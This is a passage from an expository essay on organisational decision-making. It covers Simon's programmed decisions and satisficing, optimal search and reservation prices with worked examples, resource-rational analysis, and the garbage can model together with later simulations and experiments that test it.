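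Other programs revise this one. Every quarter, for instance, a manager might raise the buffer if the warehouse has run out more than once, or recalculate K and h when rents and wages change. March and Simon noted that such programs roughly follow the organisation's hierarchy, so that people higher up mainly produce changes to the programs of people lower down. Simon's 1997 commentary makes a similar point about executives. An executive who approves a contract also affects how the next hundred are handled, including which ones subordinates will settle without asking.

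If the supplier replies that it no longer makes the part, none of the three steps applies, so the clerk passes the problem to a supervisor. The firm may still have a program for this, such as asking three approved suppliers for prices and buying the cheapest part that meets the specification. March and Simon thought that organisations rarely build a new response from nothing, and mostly recombine programs they already have.

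If no supplier makes the part, the firm has to solve a problem. March and Simon expected people to look first at things their own unit controls, so the warehouse might find a substitute on its shelves. Next they try to change things that other units control, perhaps by asking the engineers to redesign the product. If that fails too, they relax the requirements and accept a worse part or a later delivery. Simon's satisficer also lowers the standard after a fruitless search, but his model of one chooser left the order of search open, while the organisation's structure settles much of it here.

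March and Simon also argued that routine work drives out planning. Someone with both a pile of purchase orders to process and a new inventory system to design will tend to do the orders first, even without much time pressure. This implies that a firm that wants new programs has to give somebody time to write them, or set a deadline. Wilden and colleagues report the criticism that some of the book's propositions are obvious, and this may be one of them.

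Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, was more pessimistic about revision. He argued that organisations change their programs mostly in small steps that make sense to top managers, and so change too little and in the wrong ways. In the warehouse, a manager might keep adjusting the buffer for a part that customers have stopped wanting. March and Simon's higher-level programs can lead to the same mistake, because the person who reviews the buffer may never be responsible for asking whether the firm should sell the part.

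### Programmed and non-programmed decisions

In lectures published as *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon placed decisions on a scale from programmed to non-programmed, and stressed that most lie between the two ends. Programmed decisions, such as reordering office supplies or working out the pay of an employee who has been ill, are repetitive enough that the organisation has a definite procedure for them. Non-programmed decisions are novel, unstructured and consequential. His example was General Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings. Simon took the word "program" from computing.

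Simon's description of the non-programmed end of the scale combines novelty, lack of structure and consequence, which don't always occur together. For example, an airline captain who refuses to take off with ice on the wings makes a consequential decision by following a strict rule. Choosing a theme for the office party may be novel and unstructured but hardly matter. A decision's place on the scale depends on whether the organisation already has a procedure for it. Importance matters mainly because people are more willing to give an important case special treatment.

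In the same lectures, Simon divided the work of deciding into three phases. Intelligence, in the military sense, means searching the environment for situations that call for a decision. Design means inventing and analysing possible courses of action. Choice means selecting one. He thought executives spend a large part of their time on intelligence, probably even more on design, and only a small part on choice. The phases do not follow a strict order, since designing an option may raise new questions that need more intelligence, and each phase contains smaller decisions with phases of their own.

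The warehouse example shows how the scale and the phases fit together. To write the program, somebody had to notice that the firm kept running out of parts, think of ways to prevent it and pick one. After that, the clerk does the intelligence work by glancing at the shelf, has no design work left to do, and makes the choice by calculation. The firm does the thinking once and uses the result many times, but it will keep using that result after conditions change unless somebody checks.

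Decisions can become more programmed as procedures improve. In 1997 Simon listed evaluating credit risks and scheduling factories among the decisions in which a computer could play an important role or do the whole job. An organisation can also make a decision less programmed by declaring a case too important for the usual rules.

### Inferences without the evidence

The clerk received the number 300 without the reasons for it. March and Simon called this uncertainty absorption, which happens when people draw inferences from evidence and pass on only the inferences. In their example, successive rounds of editing turn a pile of survey questionnaires into a printed table. A reader of the table cannot see which answers were illegible or how the editors classified the odd ones.

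Suppose the sales department's representatives had guessed that sales would be anywhere from 200 to 600 parts a quarter, depending on whether one large customer renewed its contract, and someone in the department settled on 300. If the customer renews and sales run at 600, the warehouse will use about 46 parts a week instead of 23, and the 55 it has left will last about eight days. If delivery takes two weeks, the warehouse will be empty for most of the second week, although the clerk has carried out every step correctly. A clerk who knew the range might have ordered earlier or telephoned the customer.

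Yet organisations could not work without this. If every clerk received every sales representative's notes, nobody would have time to read them. In his 1997 commentary, Simon treats attention as the scarce resource in an organisation full of information. A single official forecast also keeps departments consistent. If production, purchasing and finance each made their own estimate, the firm might buy parts for 600 products and hire workers for 200. As with the ten boat-builders, departments can do better with one mediocre forecast that they all use than with several good ones that conflict.

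Uncertainty absorption also gives power to whoever does it. March and Simon observed that the people who receive such a summary can disbelieve it but seldom check it, so they have to rely on what they know of the source. This reliance resembles authority as Simon defined it. The clerk lets the sales department's judgement guide the order without examining the merits of that judgement, although the sales department has no right to give the clerk instructions.

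Senior decision makers also rely on premises that others have shaped. Before D-Day, Eisenhower's chief weather adviser, James Stagg, had to turn the conflicting opinions of separate teams of forecasters into one forecast. Simon used Eisenhower's D-Day decision as his example of a non-programmed decision, but one of its premises was a forecast in which Stagg had already resolved much of the disagreement.

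### Departments that see their own problem

Simon thought loyalty to a department was both useful and harmful. A fire chief free to decide that parks matter more than fire engines would cause chaos, and no administrator can weigh every human value in each decision. But people who identify with a department will put its welfare above the general good when the two conflict, so Simon wanted a separate agency to draw up the budget. He came to suspect that departments also affect what their members notice.

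Dearborn and Simon's 1958 study tested this on only 23 executives, all from one large manufacturing company and attending a training course. Each read a written case about a company's troubles and wrote down the one problem they thought a new president should deal with first.

Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives named the need to clarify the company's organisation, compared with four of the other 18. Three of the four accounting executives also named sales, which Dearborn and Simon explained by the accountants' work analysing product profitability. The three who mentioned human relations worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department.

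If the ten sales answers had been spread at random among the 23 people, the chance of five or more of the six sales executives giving one would have been between 3 and 4 percent. So chance is not a very good explanation, but the study was tiny, and everyone in it worked for the same firm. The explanation for the accountants also came after the result. If they had named the company's finances, that would have counted as support for the theory too.

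Thirty years later James Walsh, in *Selectivity and selective perception* (1988), tested the idea again with a different method. He measured managers' whole work histories, the beliefs they used to organise information, and three aspects of how they handled an ill-structured case. The managers did not appear to be the narrow thinkers earlier writers had expected. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional Background as a Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception*, moved the research from the classroom to the field. They found that top executives' functional backgrounds affected which changes they perceived in their organisations' effectiveness, but not in their organisations' environments.

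Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, replicated both Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's, and concluded that the two had disagreed because their procedures differed. Managers who were encouraged to identify more problems perceived more broadly. Dearborn and Simon had asked for a single problem, so their executives may have seen several and named the most familiar one. Beyer and colleagues also found that managers with experience in an area mostly perceived less of certain kinds of problem, which they called selective imperception. Their evidence suggests that managers with experience in a department may be as likely to overlook some problems because of it as to notice others.

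This weakens the idea that a department determines what its members can see, but it fits Simon's theory of premises quite well, because the experimenters supplied a premise through the form of their question. A chief executive who asks each department head for the company's biggest problem is likely to get a list of departmental problems, but could get a broader list by asking each of them for five.

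## The optimisers' view: treat the decision as the best choice available

An economist can accept Simon's account of how a warehouse reorders parts or an admiralty designs a ship, and still see no reason to include it in a theory of choice. Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for leaving it out in 1953. He held that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand. Whether its assumptions are realistic is irrelevant, he argued, because they never are. A theory has to leave out almost all the details of a situation to explain much of it with few assumptions.

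His first example came from physics. The formula s = ½gt² gives the distance a body falls through a vacuum in t seconds. It also works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, but fails badly for a feather. The air pressure is the same for both, so the only way to find out whether it is "close enough" to zero is to drop things and time them, not to measure the pressure.

Friedman's human example was an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the mathematics of colliding balls and solves the equations before each shot. He doesn't, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get much the same results some other way. Friedman thought firms similarly behave as if they knew their cost and demand curves and chose the most profitable output, whatever their managers say about how they set prices. He compared testing this theory by asking managers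 to testing theories of long life by asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

He also gave a reason why the "as if" should hold. A firm may choose by habit or even by chance, but if its choices happen to be close to the most profitable ones, it will prosper and grow, and if they aren't, it will lose money and eventually close. The firms that survive competition will therefore behave as if they maximised profit, however their managers decide. This is a good argument about industries with many firms and plenty of time. It is much weaker for the two managers who quarrelled over Milwaukee's playgrounds, because no rival department could put them out of business.

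### Stopping early can be optimal

Ending a search early, as satisficing does, can be consistent with maximising. George Stigler, the economist who had found the $39.93 diet, showed this in *The Economics of Information* (1961) by counting the cost of search, mainly the searcher's time. A buyer should keep asking for prices until one more enquiry costs as much as it can be expected to save.

Suppose half the sellers of some good charge $2 and the other half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. With two enquiries the expected lowest price is $2.25, with three it is $2.125, and with four it is $2.0625. If an enquiry costs 10 cents, a buyer who wants one unit should make three, because the third saves an expected 12.5 cents and the fourth would save only 6.25. A buyer who wants ten units saves ten times as much from each enquiry and should make six. Both buyers are maximising,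 even though neither sees every price.

In Simon's house sale, by contrast, the offers come one at a time. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, solved this version of the problem for people looking for work, and the same mathematics fits a house. Suppose each offer costs the seller c to obtain, and let f(x) be the probability density of an offer of x. Let V be the amount the seller can expect to net by refusing the current offer and carrying on in the best possible way. An offer above V is better than carrying on by x − V. The seller should therefore set V where the expected gain from one more offer equals its cost:

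∫ (x − V) · f(x) dx = c, integrating over all offers x above V.

If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 (in thousands of dollars, say) and each costs 2, this becomes

(100 − V)² / 200 = 2, so V = 80.

The seller should refuse anything below 80 and take the first offer that reaches it. Economists call this figure the reservation price. Here it is also what the seller nets on average, because at exactly 80 the seller would be equally well off accepting or starting again. One offer in five qualifies, so a sale takes five offers on average and costs 10. The offers that qualify average 90, which leaves a net of 80.

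| Seller's fixed standard | Average price | Average number of offers | Cost of offers | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (takes the first offer) | 50 | 1 | 2 | 48 |
| 60 | 80 | 2.5 | 5 | 75 |
| 70 | 85 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 90 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 95 | 10 | 20 | 75 |

A seller who settled on 70 because it sounded about right would lose only 1.7. Optimisers can cite this because their prediction is nearly correct even for someone who never did the calculation, and Simon can cite it because the calculation was hardly worth doing. The optimal rule also has the same form as the satisficer's. A property firm could have an analyst work out 80 once and tell its sales staff to accept nothing less, and the staff would then be following a performance program of the kind March and Simon described.

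Simon's seller lowers the standard after a run of bad offers, whereas the optimal seller keeps it at 80, because the money already spent is gone either way and the thirtieth offer is as likely to be good as the first. With a deadline, the optimal seller lowers the standard too. If waiting is free but only four more offers will come, the best plan is to hold out for 69.5, then 62.5, then 50, and then take whatever comes. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (Katriel, 2025) solves a version in which the seller has a deadline and offers arrive at random times. A falling standard is therefore poor evidence of satisficing unless the observer knows that the seller had no deadline.

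### What the seller has to know

To get 80 from the formula, the seller has to know the cost of an offer and the whole distribution of offers, and be confident that neither will change. Simon had derived such a price in his 1955 appendix, six years before Stigler's article, and noted that calculating it requires virtually complete information about later offers. Katriel's solution still assumes the distribution is known. Stigler acknowledged that someone entering a wholly new market would not know how widely prices vary or, therefore, how much to search, and he left that problem to others.

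Overestimating the range of offers hurts the seller more than underestimating it. Suppose the seller believes that offers run up to 80 when they really run up to 100. The formula then gives a reservation price of about 62, and the seller still nets about 76. If the seller believes they run up to 120, the formula gives about 98. Only one offer in 52 is that good, so waiting for it costs about 105 and the seller loses about 6. McCall described the same errors without numbers: job seekers who overrate their prospects stay unemployed too long, and those who underrate them stop searching too soon.

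A satisficer who starts at 98 with the same inflated hopes, but comes down by 3 after each refusal, nets about 75. Lowering the standard loses money for a seller who knows the odds, but gives some protection to one who doesn't. An optimiser would answer that the overconfident seller should learn from the offers too, and McCall outlined how. After each offer, the job seeker revises the estimated distribution by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, and recalculates the reservation price. That would probably beat coming down by 3 each time, but it requires much more arithmetic.

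The best evidence for the optimisers comes from home sales. Merlo, Ortalo-Magné and Rust (2008), in *The Home Selling Problem*, studied the complete histories of 780 homes sold through an estate agency in England between 1995 and 1998. In 77 per cent of cases the seller never changed the asking price, which looks like inertia. The economists built a model in which sellers maximise what they expect to net, know roughly what their home will fetch, and pay a small fixed cost whenever they change the asking price. The model reproduced the unchanging prices and most other features of the data. A tiny cost was enough to do this, about £10 on a £100,000 home according to a later draft, Merlo, Ortalo-Magné and Rust (2013).

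This result is impressive because economists had often assumed that only a large cost or a psychological quirk could explain such sticky prices, but it is weaker evidence for the optimisers over Simon than it first appears. If a £10 cost is enough to stop a maximiser from changing the price, a seller who simply left it alone would have lost very little in most weeks. Sellers in the same data also tended to cut the price after a spell without offers, and by more the longer the home had been on the market. The model's sellers do that, but so would any seller who lowers their standard after disappointment.

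### Simon's case against "as if"

Simon accepted Friedman's physics but thought he had drawn the wrong lesson from it. The vacuum formula works for a falling ball because air hardly affects it, so the assumption of a vacuum is nearly true in that case. In his Nobel lecture, Simon remarked that nobody would use the formula for a heavy body sinking in molasses. He also pointed out that economists who accept a theory because its predictions are good enough are themselves satisficing.

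His more serious reply was that the successful predictions could be made without the theory. The most familiar one is that people buy less of something when its price rises. Simon quoted Gary Becker, who sympathised with the optimisers, as saying that this follows largely from the change in what people can afford and hardly at all from their decision rule. If shoppers each have $100 and divide it at random between bread and everything else, then at $5 a loaf they can buy 0 to 20 loaves and will buy 10 on average. At $10 they can buy 0 to 10 and will buy 5 on average, so demand falls as the price rises even though nobody is maximising anything.

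Simon also used the example of top executives' pay, which rises with the logarithm of a company's size. Economists had derived this from profit maximisation only by adding special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed. Simon derived it from a single customary ratio between a manager's salary and those of the manager's immediate subordinates. He concluded in 1978 that nobody had yet found a fact in market-wide data that required maximisation to explain it. The English house sales don't clearly provide such a fact either.

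Simon also argued that the optimisers' theory fails Friedman's own test, which is whether it predicts what people do. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people sometimes gave far too little weight to what they already knew and sometimes ignored new evidence. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found equally large departures from expected-utility theory in people's decisions about whether to buy flood insurance. Optimisers had never claimed that people perform the calculations, but these studies suggested that people's choices don't match the results of the calculations either. Defenders can still say that such errors cancel out in a market or fade with practice, which may be true of some markets but has to be shown for each one.

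Sometimes there is no best choice for the theory to predict. If only two firms supply a town with cement, the most profitable output for each depends on what the other will do. The French economist Cournot got an answer in the nineteenth century by assuming that each firm watches the other's output and treats it as fixed. Simon pointed out in 1976 that this is an assumption about the procedure the firms follow, and that the rival solutions rest on similar assumptions. Since a few large firms dominate many industries, he thought economists had to take the problem seriously.

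### The best answer to a simpler problem

Simon accepted optimising as a technique. In the 1950s he worked with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on a rule for setting a factory's output month by month when sales go up and down. Changing output is expensive because the factory has to hire people or lay them off, but if output stays steady, stocks pile up or run out. Finding the best plan for all future months at once was far beyond the computers of the time.

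The team's solution was to pretend that every cost grows with the square of a deviation. A version that looks only one month ahead shows why that helps. Let P be this month's output, P₀ last month's, I₀ the present stock, I* the stock the firm wants and S this month's sales. The factory chooses P to minimise

a · (P − P₀)² + b · (I₀ + P − S − I*)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

P = [a · P₀ + b · (S + I* − I₀)] / (a + b).

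This is a weighted average of last month's output and the output that would bring the stock exactly to its target. If a and b are equal, last month's output was 100, sales will be 120 and the stock is on target, the factory should make 110. A clerk can work this out with a desk calculator. If sales are uncertain, the clerk uses expected sales for S and can ignore how uncertain they are, because with squared costs the spread of possible sales adds the same amount to the expected total cost whatever P is.

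The real rule also covered future months, but it had the same simple form. Simon was clear that it was optimal only in the world of the model, and that somebody had to check the squared-cost assumption before each use. Suppose demand for a product will be either 80 or 120 with equal chance, and the firm can't carry stock over. Under the squared-cost rule, the firm would make 100. If each missing unit really costs 9 and each surplus unit 1, the average cost is 100 for making 100 units and 20 for making 120.

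According to Giarlotta and Petralia, this research prompted Simon to write his 1955 paper on the satisficing chooser. Simon regarded the rule as a satisficer's shortcut, but Muth, another member of the team, used it to defend perfect rationality. Muth saw the squared-cost case as a model of how rational people cope with uncertainty, and proposed in 1961 that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. His idea became known as rational expectations and influenced economics far more than satisficing did. The two men disagreed about how the formula relates to the world, so the formula alone can't show which of them was right.

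### The cost of working out the cost

Stigler's approach is open to a further objection, usually called the regress argument. Simon gave a version of it in his Nobel lecture, arguing that adding information costs makes the chooser's problem harder, because the chooser now has to work out the supply and demand curves as well as the costs and benefits of working them out more accurately.

To set a reservation price, the house seller needs the distribution of offers, and estimating that takes time, perhaps an afternoon with the records of recent sales. Whether the afternoon is worth spending depends on how much a better estimate would improve the price, which the seller would also have to estimate, and that takes time too. Each estimate is at least as hard as the one before it, and a strict maximiser has no grounds for stopping at any of them.

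One answer, Friedman's, is that the seller doesn't calculate anything, and the economist who describes the seller's behaviour as optimal can do the calculation without time pressure. This stops the regress, but something other than calculation then has to bring the seller to the right price. Practice might do that for a firm that sells hundreds of houses a year. Simon himself allowed that in the long run, aspiration levels that adapt to experience might lead to the same choices as an optimum that includes the costs of search. But most families sell only a few houses in a lifetime, so they have little experience to adapt to.

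A better answer is that each further level of calculation usually offers less to gain. A seller who already holds out for 70 would gain only 1.7 from knowing the right standard perfectly, and must gain less than that from working out how carefully to estimate it. That seller can stop at any level and lose little. But this works only for sellers who start out roughly right. The overconfident seller who is waiting for 98 could gain about 86 from a better estimate but doesn't know it.

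The remaining answer is to stop at some level and use a rule that no calculation has justified, which amounts to satisficing about how to decide. The regress argument therefore shows that nobody could make their choices optimal by calculation alone, though those choices could still be optimal.

### Resource-rational analysis

Since the 2010s some psychologists and computer scientists have tried to combine the two positions under the name of resource-rational analysis. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths are among its best-known advocates. They keep Simon's premise that people decide by procedures that use up time and attention, and the economists' premise that people do as well as they can. Let H be the set of procedures that a mind with given limits could carry out. The analyst looks for the procedure h in H that maximises

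(expected value of the choice h leads to) − (expected cost of carrying h out).

For the house, H might contain three procedures. Taking the first offer nets 48, holding out for 70 nets 78.3, and working out the best standard nets 80 minus k, where k is the cost of working it out. If k is more than 1.7, holding out for 70 is the resource-rational procedure, so the satisficer is optimal.

The obvious objection is that an analyst can choose k to fit whatever the seller does. If the seller holds out for 70, the analyst can set k at 3 and call the seller optimal, and if the seller holds out for 80, the analyst can do the same by setting k at 1. The analyst has similar freedom in choosing H, since adding the standard that falls by 3 a day might change which standard is best. As with Simon's aspiration levels, the solution is to measure k beforehand.

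It is also unclear why we should expect people to have found the best procedure. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, gives a reason for doubt, although the paper is not about resource-rational analysis. Liu's decision maker is like an investor reading a company's annual report. The investor knows in general how accounts, managers' choices and audits produce such a report, but has no table of how likely this particular report would be from a sound company or a failing one. Liu proved that no fast method can always find the best action in such cases, unless one action is best whatever the truth is, in which case the investor needn't read the report. The proof assumes that P ≠ PP, which is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP because P ≠ NP implies it.

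The result holds even with only two possible reports. Settling for an approximately best action doesn't help much either. If P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee more after every report than the investor could guarantee by ignoring them all. The problem becomes manageable if the investor accepts occasional serious misjudgements and the number of possible reports is limited. The investor can then simulate many companies and reports, and do what worked best in the simulations.

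These theorems are about the worst case. Every fast method fails on some reports, but the ones a bank's loan officers read may all be easy, just as it proved possible to find the shortest tour of 81,998 Korean bars. Still, the theorems rule out the view that people are Bayesian optimisers who fall a little short because they are busy. An analyst has to ask which of the feasible procedures does best on a particular kind of problem. Simon had expected this in 1976. He granted that one could formally turn satisficing into optimising by including the effort of computation, but said that the problem would then be to devise workable procedures.

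### Evidence that would separate the two views

Ordinary market data will seldom show whether people use the best procedure or only a good one, because near the optimum the two lead to almost the same result. Simon advised economists to run their predictions under both assumptions and worry only when the answers differ. To learn which theory is true of people, a researcher has to create situations where the two predictions differ.

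The house sale suggests several tests. An experimenter could tell people the exact distribution of offers and the cost of each one, and give them no deadline. They would then have nothing to learn, and an optimiser's standard should stay at 80 after any number of bad offers. If standards fall anyway, deadlines and learning can't be the explanation. The experimenter could then let the sellers go back to offers they have refused. *Applications. Markov Models*, a mathematical treatment of stopping problems, proves that this changes nothing for the optimal seller, who uses the same reservation price and never goes back. A seller whose standard has dropped from 80 to 74 might well return to an earlier offer of 76.

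Raising the cost of each offer is another test. If it goes from 2 to 8, the best standard drops from 80 to 60, and an optimiser should use 60 from the first offer. A satisficer who relies on experience would start too high and lower the standard gradually.

Researchers can also look at facts that ought to be irrelevant, such as what the seller originally paid for the house. Merlo and colleagues note that David Genesove and Christopher Mayer used the purchase price to explain why owners of flats in Boston were so reluctant to cut their asking prices in a falling market. In their explanation, owners measured losses from the purchase price, which an optimiser would ignore. Sellers who paid a lot may also owe the bank a lot, so a fair test has to compare sellers with similar debts.

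None of these tests refutes resource-rational analysis, because its defenders can say that keeping track of a fixed standard itself takes effort. To support this, they would have to measure that effort in one task, for example by how much money people give up to avoid it, and then use the same figure to predict what those people do in another task. If the prediction fails and a simple rule fitted to the first task correctly predicts behaviour in the second, the simple rule is the better theory. When studying managers, a researcher can also compare the steps each theory predicts with a record of the steps the managers took.

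## The garbage can model: problems, solutions and choices meet by timing

Simon and the optimisers disagree about how people get from a problem to a choice, but both assume that the choice is an attempt to deal with the problem. Simon's co-author James March came to doubt that this is always true. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) argued that some organisations connect problems and choices only loosely, and that timing largely determines which problems, if any, a choice settles.

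### Organised anarchies

Cohen and colleagues based the idea mainly on studies of universities, which they called organised anarchies. An organised anarchy has unclear and inconsistent preferences, and its members often discover what they want by acting. They do not understand how the organisation's methods work, so they rely on trial and error and on whatever happened to work before. The people involved in any decision also keep changing as other demands on their time change. Cohen and colleagues thought that almost every organisation is partly like this some of the time, but that the theory would never describe all of an organisation's activities.

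They pictured four separate streams flowing through such an organisation:

- Problems can be anything that concerns people inside or outside it, including pay, status, family troubles and crises in the news.
- Solutions are things that somebody already has to offer. A computer, they wrote, is "an answer actively looking for a question".
- Participants come and go.
- Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect the organisation to decide something, such as whom to hire or how to spend some money.

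In the garbage can model, a choice opportunity is a can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. The mixture depends partly on which other cans are around and how quickly somebody empties them. For instance, a meeting to appoint a lecturer may turn into an argument about teaching loads because the people in the room are angry about them.

### The simulation

Cohen and colleagues turned a simplified version of this into a computer program. Each run has 20 time periods, 10 participants, 10 choices and 20 problems. Participants have a certain amount of energy to spend in each period, and problems take energy to solve. A run goes like this:

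1. In each of the first ten periods, one new choice and two new problems enter, in an order fixed beforehand.
2. The program attaches each problem to one of the choices open to it, picking the one that seemed closest to completion at the end of the previous period. This is the choice with the smallest gap between the energy it needs and the energy it has received.
3. Each participant spends all of that period's energy on one choice, and picks it by the same rule.
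4. The program multiplies the participants' energy by 0.6, a figure that stands for the supply of solutions, and adds the result to what the choice has already received.
5. The organisation makes the choice once the accumulated energy is at least as great as the total that the problems now attached to it require. Those problems are then solved.

Together, the participants have 5.5 units of energy per period, or 110 over the run, which the multiplier reduces to 66. Each problem needs 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units, depending on the load, so the 20 problems need 22, 44 or 66 in total. Even under the heaviest load, the organisation could solve everything if it wasted no energy.

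Cohen and colleagues also varied the access structure, which determines which choices a problem can enter, and the decision structure, which determines which choices a participant can work on.

| Type | Access structure | Decision structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsegmented | Any problem can enter any choice | Anyone can work on any choice |
| Hierarchical | Only important problems can enter important choices | Only important people can work on important choices |
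| Specialised | Each problem can enter only one choice | Each person can work on only one choice |

Important people could have more energy than others, less, or the same amount. With three loads, three access structures, three decision structures and three distributions of energy, there were 81 kinds of organisation. The researchers ran each with four combinations of entry orders, which made 324 runs.

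### Resolution, flight and oversight

Suppose a university has to appoint a lecturer, and two quarrels have become attached to the appointment, one about teaching loads and one about the treatment of junior staff. Each needs 2.2 units of energy, so the appointment needs 4.4. Four people attend, each with 0.55 units to spend, so together they add 4 × 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.32 per period. The appointment can then happen in three ways:

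- **Resolution.** Everyone stays. The total is 3.96 after three periods and 5.28 after four, so in the fourth period the university makes the appointment and settles both quarrels.
- **Flight.** After two periods the total is 2.64. A budget review then begins and both quarrels move there. The appointment now needs no energy at all, so the university makes it, and the quarrels continue in the budget review.
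- **Oversight.** The vacancy comes up while both quarrels are already attached to the budget review. The four people make the appointment immediately.

If only one quarrel leaves after two periods, the 2.64 already spent is enough to settle the other, which needs 2.2. Cohen and colleagues counted such mixed cases as resolution and acknowledged that this slightly overstated how common it was.

Even so, only 40 per cent of choices resolved any problems. Flight and oversight accounted for the other 60 per cent, and the article does not give separate figures for the two. The percentage of choices made by resolution varied a great deal:

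| Load | Unsegmented access | Hierarchical access | Specialised access | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 38 | 61 | 65 | 55 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 60 | 30 |
| Heavy | 35 | 23 | 50 | 36 |
| All | 26 | 37 | 58 | 40 |

On average the organisation made nine of its ten choices but solved fewer than eight of its 20 problems. Participants and problems tended to move together from choice to choice, so real people in their position would feel they were always working on the same problems. When the structure was hierarchical, important choices were less likely than unimportant ones to solve problems. Among choices that arrived early, the organisation made 86 per cent of the important ones by flight or oversight, compared with 54 per cent of the unimportant ones. Cohen and colleagues linked this to the way important decisions in large organisations often seem to just happen. A simpler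 explanation for part of the difference is that few problems can enter the most important choices in a hierarchical access structure, so those choices often have no problems attached.

Cohen and colleagues also applied the model to universities that run short of money. In a small, rich college with no restrictions on which people and problems could go to which choices, the proportion of choices made by resolution fell from 100 per cent to zero when the load rose from light to moderate, and returned to 100 per cent when the load fell again. They predicted a series of magazine articles about presidents who had guided their universities back to peace and progress. In the model, the recovery comes from assumptions about the market for staff and the university's attractiveness to people with problems, rather than from anything the president does.

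### A decision that answers no problem

Like Simon's satisficer, the simulated organisation stops when it meets a standard, but the standard is the combined difficulty of the problems attached to a choice at that moment. A house seller who gets poor offers lowers the asking price on purpose, whereas in a decision by flight the standard falls because problems have left the choice, whether or not anyone intended it.

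An outsider who saw only the vacancy, the quarrels and the appointment would probably conclude that the university had appointed this lecturer to settle the quarrels. That would be true if the decision was made by resolution, but not if it was made by flight. In the case of flight, a decision program in which the university searched for a candidate who would satisfy both sides might produce the right name, but it would be wrong about every step and would wrongly predict that the quarrels were over.

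### Lockstep

For almost thirty years, few people looked closely at the model's computer program. Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) reran it in *Recycling the Garbage Can* and found that its participants and problems moved in lockstep. They concluded that the simulation was incompatible with the verbal theory, and that the theory needed a fundamental overhaul.

Fioretti and Lomi's *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (2008) explains how this happens. Problems and participants choose where to go by the same measure, so without restrictions they all go to the same place. Inamizu (2006), in *Re-examination of "garbage can model" using multi agent simulator*, also found that participants, and sometimes problems, move together in unsegmented structures. In the lecturer example, the four people would leave for the budget review along with the quarrels. The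 program would then make the appointment with nobody present, using energy left over from earlier meetings.

The simulation has no separate stream of solutions either, only the multiplier of 0.6, so it provides no evidence for the theory's claim that solutions exist before the problems they are used on.

Johan Olsen replied to the critics that the design was deliberate. According to Fioretti and Lomi, he said it conveyed that members of an organisation keep meeting the same problems without solving them. But Cohen and colleagues had presented this as a result of the simulation, and a simulation cannot support a claim that its designers built into it. John Padgett, quoted in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* by Glynn, Greve and Rao, defended the model differently. He called the herding a nonessential feature of the code but accepted that it drove a number of the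 results. If he is right, running the model without the herding should show which results survive.

### Rebuilding the model

Fioretti and Lomi built an agent-based version of the garbage can model. Participants, choice opportunities, solutions and problems are separate objects that move at random over a grid, and a decision can happen when the right ones land on the same square. Five of the eight original findings still held, including that decisions rarely resolved problems, that participants kept meeting the same problems, and that important choices tended to solve less than unimportant ones. The other three findings did not hold. Important problems no longer had priority, the choices that the organisation failed to make were no longer mainly the most and least important ones, and the effects of the access and decision structures no longer depended on each other.

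The rarity of resolution follows almost directly from the random movement, so it is a less impressive result than it looks. Suppose each kind of object has a one-in-ten chance of being on a given square. The chance that a participant, an opportunity and a solution meet there is then nine in 10,000 when no problem is present, and one in 10,000 when a problem is present. Resolution also requires the participants to have enough energy. Fioretti and Lomi found that oversight was more common than resolution at every setting they tried, whereas in the 1972 model resolution was the most common style when access was specialised. Their version shows that chance meetings rarely solve problems, but it does not show how often real organisations leave such meetings to chance.

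Glynn and colleagues modelled the organisation as a queue instead. Suppose one employee receives nine problems every ten hours on average, at random times, and takes an average of an hour to solve each. If the employee deals with every problem, the average time from arrival to solution is ten hours. If the employee turns away any problem that arrives when two are already waiting, the average for the rest falls to 1.9 hours, but about 21 per cent of problems are never dealt with. A manager who looked only at speed would prefer the second arrangement. (Dropping a problem is not quite flight in the original sense, since a problem that takes flight is still in the organisation.)

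Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012), in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, tested the model on people. They had 64 volunteers play a smaller version on computers in groups of four, with eight choices and 16 problems. The software moved the problems, and the players decided where to spend their effort. Players earned more money if their group solved more problems. Flight and oversight accounted for 62 per cent of the groups' choices, compared with 60 per cent in the simulation. The groups solved about three problems per run, compared with 2.6 in the simulation.

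The players followed the simulation's rule of going to the choice nearest completion in only 57 per cent of their moves. In 34 per cent they went to the one furthest from it. Simulated players who moved at random solved about six problems, twice as many as the real ones, so the rule was a poor one for the group. The groups did not improve over ten runs. In interviews, players from unsuccessful groups said they had confused each other by changing tactics.

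This is good evidence that people often go where a decision looks easiest, and that groups that do so can make many choices while solving few problems. It is much weaker evidence about organised anarchies. The players had a clear goal and fixed membership, and they knew what their effort would do, so the experiment lacked all three conditions that the theory is about.

Evidence from workplaces is more limited. *On the "yarisugoshi" phenomenon* (Takahashi, 2023) reports on surveys designed to detect decision by flight in Japanese organisations. About half of respondents had experienced *yarisugoshi* (roughly, letting something pass), and it was more common when their workload was heavier, as the model predicts. Takahashi thinks it helps organisations to cope with overload and incompetent supervisors. But neither a survey of people's experiences nor the simulation's 60 per cent can show what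 proportion of an organisation's decisions come about in this way.

### How far this contradicts Simon

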